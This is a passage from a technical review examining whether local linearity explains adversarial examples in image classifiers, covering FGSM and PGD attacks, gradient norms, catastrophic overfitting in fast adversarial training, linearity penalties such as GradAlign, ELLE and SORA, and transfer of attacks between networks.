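It equals 1 for a linear function. But it ignores the lengths of the gradients, so it misses a slope that fades or grows without turning. It can also exaggerate the failure of the first-order rule, because the change in f depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the step:

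f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Suppose an ℓ2 attacker steps along the gradient, and during the step the gradient gains a perpendicular component as long as the original gradient. The cosine similarity between the starting and final gradients falls to 0.71, but the score still changes exactly as the linear approximation predicts, because the perpendicular component doesn't affect the score along the step.

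Curvature can also be read from the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If λ is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, a step of Euclidean length r adds a second-order term of at most ½λr². An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a length of ε√d, so the term can reach ½λε²d. The eigenvalues describe only the immediate surroundings of x, however, and they mix two kinds of curvature:

∇²ℓ = JᵀHJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ)∇²fₖ.

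Here J holds the gradients of the class scores fₖ, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores. Qin and colleagues point out that JᵀHJ is the curvature the loss would have if the network were replaced by its linear approximation. Only the sum on the right comes from curvature in the network. In a ReLU network, that sum is zero everywhere except at the creases, where the second derivatives do not exist. The eigenvalues at a typical image therefore depend on how steep the scores are and how confident the network is, but not on how the slope changes at the next crease.

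Qin and colleagues cite a finding from a 2018 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others that the loss curves most along its own gradient. One would expect this even from a perfectly linear classifier. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w that gives the correct class a probability of p, the second-derivative matrix of the loss is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so all of the curvature lies along w, which is also the line of the loss gradient.

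For ReLU networks, researchers also measure the size of the linear regions. If unit i has the weighted sum zᵢ(x), including its bias, the distance to the crease where it switches is

|zᵢ(x)| / ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖₂,

provided that no other crease comes first. If every crease lies beyond the reach of the budget, the network is exactly linear within it. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the creases are packed. They add small random noise to the network's biases, calculate the expected amount of crease per unit of volume around each input, and average over the data. The result, which they call local complexity, does not record how much the slope changes at each crease.

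### Many small pieces in one dimension

Three functions of one variable show why the number of pieces is a poor guide to linearity. Each function changes slope every 0.0005, so a step of ε = 0.1 crosses 200 pieces.

| Slopes | First-order prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between 11 and 9 | 1.1 or 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Start at 10 and fall by 0.1 at each crease | 1.0 | About 0 |
| Alternate between 30 and −10 | 3.0 or −1.0 | 1.0 |

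The top function is nearly linear at the scale of ε because each change in slope cancels the one before. The middle function is not nearly linear. Its slope changes by only a twentieth as much at each crease, but the changes all have the same sign and add up, so the function rises by about 0.25 halfway through the step and then falls back. The wide random networks of Bubeck and colleagues resemble the top function, since a step crosses thousands of creases whose effects mostly cancel.

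The bottom function stays within 0.01 of a straight line with a slope of 10, but its gradient is useless to an attacker because it points the wrong way from half of all starting points. Estimating the slope from two points 0.05 apart would easily give the right direction. A function can therefore be close to a straight line over the perturbation budget without being close to its own first-order approximation, as FGSM requires it to be.

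All three functions have regions of the same size and second derivatives of zero inside them, so only the gap between prediction and outcome shows how different the functions are.

### Gradient norms and measured vulnerability

If the first-order rule holds, a network's vulnerability should depend on the dual norm of its gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, trained with several methods and regularisation strengths. They attacked each network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one step in an 8-bit image. When they plotted vulnerability against the average norm of the loss gradient, the networks fell almost on a single curve, regardless of training method.

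This is good evidence that gradient size largely determines vulnerability at that budget. PGD does not assume a constant gradient, so it could have revealed vulnerability in networks with small gradients at the original images but strong curvature nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that large gradients are the primary cause of adversarial examples. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were also almost proportional across the networks, as they would be if each network spread its sensitivity over many pixels in a similar way, which fits the 2014 account of many small contributions.

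The curve is weaker evidence that gradients are constant. If every network's loss rose by only a third of the first-order prediction, the networks would still fall on one curve. Most of the plotted networks had also received some form of regularisation or adversarial training, and common perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 are about six times larger than the one in this experiment. So the experiment supports the first-order account best for very small perturbations.

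Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report gradient norms for much larger networks. They tested publicly available ImageNet networks on 10,000 validation images at ε = 4/255. The networks included a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and two Swin transformers, which process an image in patches. The table covers the versions with ordinary training.

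| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 10-step PGD | Mean ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.35% | 0.25% | 3,013 |
| Swin-B | 84.84% | 2.77% | 3,892 |
| Swin-L | 86.13% | 2.07% | 2,408 |

By the first-order rule, a gradient norm of 3,013 means that the attack raises the loss by about 47 if pixels run from 0 to 1, and by more if the gradient was taken with respect to rescaled inputs. A network that gives the correct class a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of only 6.9. If these averages were typical, the attack would succeed even if the prediction were several times too high. They may not be typical, because they include images that the network already gets wrong, and the loss gradient is usually largest on those.

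On the few images where PGD failed against the ResNet-50, the mean gradient norm was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than on the images where it succeeded. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that uses several loss functions and does not rely on gradients alone, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so it succeeded on those images too. The network was probably so confident on these images that the loss was flat around them, although its scores still changed steeply enough for an attack to work.

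A network can become closer to linear and harder to fool at the same time if its score gradients are small. Patel and Montúfar discuss an observation by Humayun and colleagues that, late in training, the number of linear regions near the data drops quite suddenly while the network becomes more robust. These networks also become nearly constant within large regions, so their gradients there are small. The gain in robustness is consistent with the first-order rule, but not with the idea that linearity alone is harmful, since fewer regions ought then to make a network easier to attack.

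### Linear behaviour on the recognised object

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested linearity directly on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, three ImageNet networks with ordinary training. They attacked the networks with the 2013 optimisation method and with the sign of the gradient, and removed the final softmax so that its curvature would not affect the test.

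They began with a strict version of the linearity hypothesis. If a network f is a single linear function of the whole image, the score change from a perturbation should not depend on the image to which it is added:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = f(δ).

The two sides of the equation were unrelated. The network is therefore not a single linear function over all inputs, but this test is stricter than the 2014 argument requires. A perturbation fed to the network on its own does not resemble a photograph, and the equation fails even for the function w·x + b unless b is zero.

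The networks were much closer to linear in a local test. Luo and colleagues took the smallest perturbation δ that caused a misclassification, averaged the scores at x and x + 2δ, and compared that average with the true score at x + δ. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than under the assumption of global linearity. With larger perturbations, the score no longer changed at the same rate, which they attribute to more ReLUs switching off.

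This is among the most relevant evidence for the hypothesis because it concerns real photographs, ordinary networks and steps as long as an attack needs. But the global assumption fails so badly that an error orders of magnitude smaller could still be large relative to the change in score. The test also compares the score with a line through two distant points rather than with the gradient at x, so the function that alternates between slopes of 30 and −10 would pass it almost perfectly.

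Luo and colleagues also tested parts of the perturbation separately. Keeping only the part inside a box around the labelled object reduced AlexNet's accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation did. Keeping only the part in the background left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. They therefore limited the linearity hypothesis to small changes in regions containing an object that the network recognises. They suggest that the network may act non-linearly elsewhere, and link this to ReLUs, which pass changes on only while active.

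A locally linear network with small gradients in the background would respond to masking in the same way, so the result does not require non-linearity there. The perturbations from the 2013 method were also concentrated on the object, so masking the object removed most of the attack. The experiment does show that the network's sensitivity depends on the image, so an attacker cannot treat AlexNet as one fixed set of weights that works equally well everywhere.

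### Why PGD succeeds where FGSM fails

PGD's advantage over FGSM is a sign of curvature within the perturbation budget, and Salvatore and colleagues treat it as evidence against the linearity hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the advantage and the effect of the curvature.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports FGSM results for an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, trained on 90% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. The table lists this network beside the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Salvatore and colleagues tested on the same dataset.

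| Network | Attack | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0 | 90.83% |
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 1/255 | 61.84% |
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 2/255 | 40.23% |
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 4/255 | 23.79% |
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 8/255 | 14.51% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | None | 0 | 94.78% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 0% |

At 8/255, a single step fooled the ResNet-18 on roughly 84% of the images it had classified correctly, while the stronger attacks fooled the WideResNet on all the images that network had classified correctly. The 16-point difference is only a rough estimate of what PGD's extra steps add, because the networks differ and AutoAttack includes more than PGD.

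On ImageNet, the strongest attacks now succeed at perturbation budgets far below the usual one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that AutoAttack reduced an ordinary Swin transformer's accuracy from 84.19% to zero at a budget of 1/255. In 2015, the networks Luo and colleagues tested still had 10% to 20% accuracy under barely visible attacks of about 15 brightness levels per pixel. However, those networks were older, and an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top five, which makes a network harder to fool.

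PGD's advantage has two possible explanations. Curvature may create the vulnerability, so that a linear network with the same gradient at x would be safe. Or the network may be vulnerable because of its gradient, and curvature only makes the worst point harder to find. An inequality from Qin and colleagues helps to separate these:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

It follows from the definition of γ, so it also holds if we replace the loss with the difference between two class scores. If an attack changes this difference enough to flip the label, the first-order change or the gap must be large.

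Suppose an attack must change the score by 1 to succeed. In one network, the first-order rule predicts a change of 3, but the gradient turns during the step, so FGSM achieves only 0.8. PGD follows the turn and achieves 1.5. Curvature makes this network somewhat harder to fool than a linear network with the same initial gradient. In another network, the rule predicts 0.4 and FGSM achieves 0.5, but PGD reaches a steeper area and achieves 1.5. Here curvature causes the vulnerability. FGSM fails and PGD succeeds against both networks, so telling them apart requires comparing the first-order prediction with the margin on each image, as well as measuring success rates.

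FGSM can fail because its step is too long. On the one-dimensional function whose slope falls from 10 to −10, a full step of 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, while half a step, which is also within the budget, raises it by 0.25. Some of the images that survived FGSM at 8/255 may therefore be misclassified after a shorter step in the same direction. Trying several step lengths would find these cases without computing another gradient.

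The evidence suggests that curvature mostly makes the worst point harder to find, at least for ordinary networks at the usual budgets. The gradient at the original image is enough to fool the ResNet-18 on most images at 8/255, and vulnerability closely followed gradient norms in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Neither result settles the question for every image. FGSM can also succeed *because* of curvature, if the slope grows during the step without changing sign, and at 1/255 it fails on many images, where PGD might depend on a changing gradient. The linearised perturbations of Sabour and colleagues failed to reproduce another image's activations, which also suggests that curvature matters for some attacks even when FGSM can change the label.

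### FGSM accuracy as a proxy for linearity

Liu and colleagues use FGSM to test their hypothesis that unlearnable data make deep networks behave more linearly. Unlearnable data are training images altered imperceptibly so that a network trained on them performs badly on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues make such data by training a linear classifier and using it to design perturbations that encode the label in a simple way. A deep network then learns this shortcut and neglects the content of the image. The researchers measure how much accuracy falls under FGSM and treat a larger fall as a sign of stronger linearity.

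Training on images altered to be unlearnable made networks easier to fool with FGSM. When half of the training images were altered, FGSM at 1/255 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained only on the clean half. Seven other ways of making data unlearnable also increased the drop, by 9.6 to 25.4 points at the same budget.

That does not show that the networks became more linear. A larger gradient or a smaller margin increases the damage from FGSM even if the gradient is no more constant than before. Liu and colleagues' measurements point to this explanation. Their perturbations generally enlarged the singular values of J, the matrix of score gradients, so the scores became more sensitive to changes in the input.

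The proxy also depends on how accurate the network was before the attack. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 83.9 points with half of the data altered but by only 72.2 points with 90% altered. By this measure, the second network would be less linear, but its accuracy fell less because it was lower to begin with. Under attack, the second network was only 2.6% accurate, compared with 5.8% for the first.

The proxy would be even more misleading for adversarially trained networks, which can be both closer to linear and much harder to fool. A direct test of the hypothesis would measure the relative gap between the true and predicted changes in score. This gap stays the same when all of a network's scores are multiplied by ten.

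## What happens when training changes local linearity

If linearity itself makes networks vulnerable, training a network to be more linear around its inputs should make it easier to fool. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights, can test this prediction because it changes both how linear the network is and how well it resists attack.

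### FGSM training in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues generated new FGSM examples throughout training and minimised the average of the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version,

½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + δ),

where δ is the FGSM perturbation.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. By comparison, networks trained on digits with every pixel moved by +0.25 or −0.25 at random still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%.

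These tests used only FGSM, the attack the network had trained on. FGSM examples made from an ordinary maxout network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made from its own gradient. No perturbation made from another model can cause more errors than FGSM on a two-class linear model, so this may be an early sign of curvature, although the difference is small.

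Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) recount in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training was ineffective against later attacks that took several smaller steps. Researchers then turned to training on PGD examples, which takes several times as long.

### One-step training as a gradient penalty

If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the first-order rule says that FGSM raises it by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. Substituting this into the 2014 objective gives

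½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁.

To first order, FGSM training is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove. Training on ℓ2 attacks penalises the ℓ2 norm instead, which amounts to double backpropagation, a method Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation. Both penalties discourage steepness but not linearity.

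Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the equivalence on the same CIFAR-10 networks they used to relate gradient norms to vulnerability. Networks trained with a gradient penalty had nearly the same gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy as those trained on one-step attacks of the corresponding strength. Seven-step PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. However, the test attacks were much smaller than the usual 8/255.

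At larger budgets, the terms that the approximation omits matter. Let R be the true loss at x + δ minus its first-order prediction. The exact objective is

ℓ(x) + ½(ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + R).

Training can reduce the loss increase from an FGSM step by shrinking the gradient, which makes the network more robust. It can also reduce the increase by making R, the nonlinear remainder, negative. The loss then rises at first and falls back before the end of the step, so the gradient can stay as large as before.

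For example, suppose that the loss at a distance t along the FGSM direction is

ℓ(x) + st(1 − t/ε),

where s is the initial slope. If sε = 8, the first-order rule predicts a rise of 8 for a full step, but the loss at x + δ is the same as at x. A step of half the length raises the loss by 2. Doubling s doubles this hidden rise and adds nothing to the training objective. PGD can still find it.

FGSM training can fail this way only if the network's scores are nonlinear in the input. The usual cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores, so when the scores are linear, the loss never falls below its first-order prediction and R cannot be negative.

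### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, a network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, varying the starting point and length of the FGSM step, and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts.

| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
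|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The failure does not show up in accuracy on unaltered images, where the two networks with no robustness are among the most accurate in the table.

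Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through the collapse. For about the first 23 passes through the training data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did. Then PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

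Gradient alignment also fell sharply. Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. In a similar run in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The network became less linear before it lost its robustness, so curvature is more likely the cause of the collapse than a side effect.

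Teymourian and colleagues also attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with steps of different lengths along the FGSM direction. Its accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller step of 2/255. A loss that rises and then falls back along that direction would produce this pattern.

Some collapsed networks classify FGSM examples better than unaltered images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, one FGSM-trained architecture averaged 36.61% accuracy on unaltered images and 88.21% on FGSM examples. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network may have learned to predict the label from the perturbation.

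The collapse tends to sustain itself because once FGSM examples have a lower loss than the original images, training on them no longer pushes the network to become flatter. Training on stronger examples can push it in that direction again. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM training without random starts collapsed several times but retained robustness when it switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse.

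The problem does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the network highly non-linear around its inputs.

### Why random starts help

FGSM from the original image moves every pixel by exactly ε, so its perturbations lie at the corners of the permitted box. Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so PGD training did not need perturbations from inside the box.

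They argue instead that random starts help because they make the perturbation shorter in Euclidean length. For a step of size α from a random start, followed by clipping to the budget, the root-mean-square length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

At α = 1.25ε, the setting Wong and colleagues recommend, the perturbation's length is 0.89ε√d. When ε is 8/255, that is about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The second-order error grows with the square of the length, so it is about a fifth smaller than with a plain FGSM step of 8/255. At α = 2ε, every pixel ends at its limit wherever it starts, so the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM, which matches the failure at 16/255 in the table.

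A plain FGSM step of 7/255 should then work as well as a random start, and it did. With early stopping, training with this step gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for plain FGSM at 8/255. This is strong evidence that FGSM training depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation.

Random starts mostly postpone the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

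Teymourian and colleagues doubt that length is the full explanation. N-FGSM, a variant that starts from stronger noise and does not clip the perturbation to the budget, also avoids collapse on CIFAR-10. They attribute its success to variation in perturbation size, which makes it harder for a network to fit the curvature of its loss to one particular step.

### Methods that enforce linearity

A more direct remedy is to penalise non-linearity during training. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty that uses the FGSM point. Qin and colleagues penalised the gap γ between the true loss and its first-order prediction. Both groups offered their penalties as alternatives to adversarial training. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, such penalties did not produce more robust networks than standard adversarial training, and Qin and colleagues' method takes about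 as much computation as PGD training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, keeps FGSM training and adds the penalty

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero if the gradient keeps its direction, however steep the loss is.

ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement), which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the cost of differentiating a gradient. It draws two random points a and b within the budget around x, picks a random point c = (1 − t)a + tb on the line between them, and adds the penalty

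[ℓ(c) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b)]².

This measures how far the loss at c is from the straight line joining the losses at a and b. It too is zero for any linear loss, however steep. If the loss is quadratic with second-derivative matrix H, the expression in brackets equals −½t(1 − t)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a), so ELLE measures curvature along random directions.

ELLE samples a and b at random, so they are usually close together along the direction of an FGSM attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM step is about 68 times as long as their typical separation along that direction. Second-order effects grow with the square of the distance, so curvature confined to the FGSM direction could ruin FGSM training while hardly affecting the ELLE penalty. GradAlign has a similar weakness because η is random. Both penalties therefore work best if a network that curves along the attack direction also curves in many others.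 Teymourian and colleagues found signs of this in a collapsed network, where gradients changed about as much along random directions as along adversarial ones.

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adds no penalty. It shortens the FGSM step when the loss curves. Let g be the gradient at the start of a step of size α, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the end. The slope along p changes from ‖g‖₁ to p·g′. If the slope falls steadily, the loss peaks at

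α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, for instance, the peak is twice as far away. In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a small constant, estimates the ratio of slopes from earlier batches, and caps α* at 2ε. For each pixel value, it then draws a step size between zero and α*. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at the cap for almost all of training, which Teymourian and colleagues take as a sign that the loss was nearly linear. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, α* kept changing, and removing the rule for α* reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

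They compared these methods at ε = 8/255 on several architectures and datasets, including CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives average accuracy under ten-step PGD. Networks with ordinary training scored below 1% in all five settings.

| Data and network | FGSM, random start | The same with GradAlign | ELLE | SORA | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 47.16% | 47.02% | 45.10% | 48.64% | 50.60% |
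| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 15.95% | 47.29% | 45.02% | 48.96% | 50.99% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.06% | 47.92% | 18.61% | 49.46% | 51.89% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 0.00% | 25.20% | 23.79% | 26.12% | 27.64% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 1.72% | 0.78% | 40.52% | 43.56% | 54.47% |

GradAlign is the cleanest test of linearity because it adds a linearity penalty to the random-start FGSM training in the first column. On the WideResNet, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 47.92%, with similar accuracy on unaltered images. On the PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where FGSM training did not collapse, the penalty made almost no difference. Enforcing linearity thus seems to help by preventing FGSM training from collapsing, and to add little robustness otherwise.

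The penalties do not always work. GradAlign failed on PathMNIST at all five strengths that Teymourian and colleagues tried, reaching at most 8.65% accuracy under attack. ELLE's average on the WideResNet was low, but its results varied widely between runs, probably because its penalty can grow large enough to cause numerical overflow.

### Stronger penalties

Teymourian and colleagues also varied the strength of the ELLE penalty, which tests more directly whether linearity does harm. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it, or the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that withstand the attack.

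| Penalty strength | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ten-step PGD | Share that withstand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.74% | 45.10% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 81.12% | 44.27% | 55% |
| 8,000 | 79.10% | 42.63% | 54% |
| 12,000 | 76.55% | 41.35% | 54% |
| 16,000 | 74.90% | 40.70% | 54% |
| 20,000 | 73.52% | 39.52% | 54% |

Accuracy under attack fell as the penalty grew because the networks became less accurate in general. The share of correct answers that survived attack hardly changed, so the drop doesn't show that linearity makes networks more vulnerable. On PathMNIST, that share rose from 51% at a penalty strength of 1,000 to 57% at 16,000, then fell to 55% at 20,000.

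If linearity were harmful, these shares should have fallen. The test is indirect, however, because the penalty varied but how linear each network became was not reported. All the networks were also trained on adversarial examples, which could have offset some of the harm from linearity.

### More linear and harder to fool

The training results contradict the simple prediction that more linear networks are less robust. FGSM-trained networks were robust while their loss was nearly linear and lost that robustness when the loss became curved. Networks with ordinary training have almost no robustness, yet they can be less locally linear than robust ones. When Teymourian and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found irregular distortions after ordinary training, whereas the loss of an FGSM-trained network was close to linear before the network lost its robustness.

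Local linearity alone does not protect a network. A steep linear function has no GradAlign or ELLE penalty, yet a small change in its input can change its output greatly. Results from training with noise are consistent with this. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to training images made a CIFAR-10 network more locally linear, while three other common image alterations did not. But in the 2014 experiments on MNIST, training with noise barely reduced the error under FGSM. The networks and data differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

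By the inequality from Qin and colleagues, the loss can change by at most the first-order change plus the gap γ, so reducing either term lowers the bound. A linearity penalty reduces γ, and training on adversarial examples reduces the first-order change by shrinking the gradient.

Most of this evidence is about the loss rather than the scores. Comparing the gap for score differences in robust and ordinary networks of the same design would strengthen the case.

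### Does the 2014 argument survive?

A defender of the linearity hypothesis can reply that linearity alone is not harmful under the 2014 argument. The predicted shift, εmn, also depends on the average weight magnitude m and the number of inputs n. Adversarial training leaves n unchanged but reduces the network's equivalent of m. The argument therefore implies that a linear network with small gradients should be robust.

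Parts of the 2014 paper support this reading. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as "a property of high-dimensional dot products", and a dot product can be small. They also point out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, could be constant near its training images. A constant function is linear with a gradient of zero, so the robust network they describe is locally linear. Their adversarial loss for logistic regression also works by lowering ‖w‖₁ relative to the scores, while the model stays exactly linear.

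Other parts of the paper are harder to reconcile with the reply. The summary attributes adversarial examples to models being "too linear, rather than too nonlinear", without mentioning the size of the gradient. The introduction contrasts networks that are easy to train because they are linear with models that "use nonlinear effects to resist adversarial perturbation". On a natural reading, making a network less linear should make it more robust. Catastrophic overfitting is a clear counterexample, because the nonlinear effects make FGSM fail but leave the network with no robustness to PGD.

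The two sets of passages are consistent if "too linear" describes a network's behaviour over the distance between images rather than within the perturbation budget. A network that is nearly flat around each image still has to be non-linear between images of different classes. But the 2014 paper does not draw this distinction, and its explanation of FGSM relies on linearity within the budget. The reply therefore works as a defence of the claim that linear behaviour with a large enough total response produces adversarial examples, but not of the claim that networks would be safer if they were less linear around their inputs.

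## Whether shared linear behaviour explains transfer between models

A network often misclassifies adversarial examples made for another network, even when the two have different architectures or were trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues called this transfer the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples and claimed to give the first explanation of it. Extreme non-linearity does not explain it well, because there is no obvious reason why several extremely non-linear functions would misclassify the same inputs, let alone assign them the same wrong class.

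### The 2014 explanation

If a model is nearly linear around an image, any perturbation that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises the model's loss, and a large enough one changes the predicted label. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and the regions of different models are likely to overlap. Under the linearity hypothesis, this overlap explains why an example made for one model can also cause errors in others.

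The size condition matters because broad regions produce transfer at a reasonable budget only if the models' gradients are already similar. Suppose an ℓ2 attacker steps along the gradient of one linear model, and let θ be the angle between that gradient and another model's. The step moves the other model's score only cos θ times as far as a direct attack of the same length. If both boundaries are equally far away, the attacker needs a budget 1/cos θ times as large. For two unrelated directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, cos θ is typically about 1/28 in magnitude and is negative half the time.

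Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this similarity comes from the data. They hypothesised that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier has about the same weights whichever subset of the data it learns from, because learning algorithms generalise. Networks that resemble it should share its weaknesses and assign an adversarial example to the same wrong class.

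Near-linearity alone would not make attacks transfer between models. The wide, untrained networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied are nearly linear, but their weights are random, so any two networks drawn independently have unrelated weights. With 10,000 input dimensions, the cosine between their gradients is typically about 0.01 in magnitude, so an attack on one would hardly affect the other.

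### Agreement on the wrong class

To test the hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples using a deep maxout network. They then took the examples that the network misclassified and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier, whose scores are linear, and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores are nonlinear. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two, because a model can match the maxout network's wrong class only when it makes an error.

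| Model | Gave the maxout network's class | Gave that class when it made an error | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% | 65% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% | 29% |

Goodfellow and colleagues concede that differences in error rate explain much of the gap in the first column. The softmax classifier matched the maxout network 3.4 times as often as the RBF network did, but it also made 2.2 times as many errors. Among cases where both models in a pair were wrong, it matched only 1.6 times as often. This comparison is still imperfect, because the softmax classifier and the RBF network made errors on different sets of images.

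Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would give 11% agreement, so the RBF network's 54.3% is high for a model chosen as the non-linear contrast. The RBF network also gave the same class as the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues infer from this that the RBF network has a strong linear component. But some digits look alike, and almost any classifier that misreads a 4, linear or not, is more likely to call it a 9 than a 0. A non-linear model with the same error rate as the softmax classifier would have been a better control.

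The paper claims only that a significant proportion of the mistakes are consistent with linear behaviour as a major cause. It accepts that the hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all the mistakes that transfer.

### The dimension of the shared region

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how broad these regions are by counting perturbations at right angles to one another that each fool a network. If g is the gradient, at most 1/α² orthogonal vectors r of length 1 can satisfy

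g·r ≥ α‖g‖₂,

rounded down and capped at the number of input dimensions. For a linear model whose boundary is a distance D away, a budget of ε allows α = D/ε, and so about (ε/D)² directions. Doubling the budget quadruples the count. The dimension therefore depends on how far the attack overshoots the boundary as well as on the network.

The experiments on MNIST used an ℓ2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. Perturbations were made to attack a source network and then tried on a target network. The last two columns are for random perturbations of length 5 within the space spanned by the successful directions.

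| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random perturbations that fool the source | Random perturbations that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Tramèr and colleagues, including Goodfellow, take the large number of adversarial directions as further evidence that networks are overly linear. Their method relies on a first-order approximation, so its success supports that reading. But for the convolutional networks, most directions did not transfer.

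Another of their attacks searched only within the linear piece of the source network that contained the image. It found adversarial examples for 93% of the test digits, but only 17% of these fooled the target network, compared with 95% for a single gradient step. To stay inside one piece, the attack has to avoid boundaries specific to the source network, which probably turns the perturbation away from directions that the networks share. An attack can therefore exploit an exactly linear part of one network without transferring to another.

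Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. Along the adversarial direction, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image. The distance between the source's boundary and the target's was 0.32 for an ordinary target and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one, so a perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together along random directions and along lines to digits of other classes.

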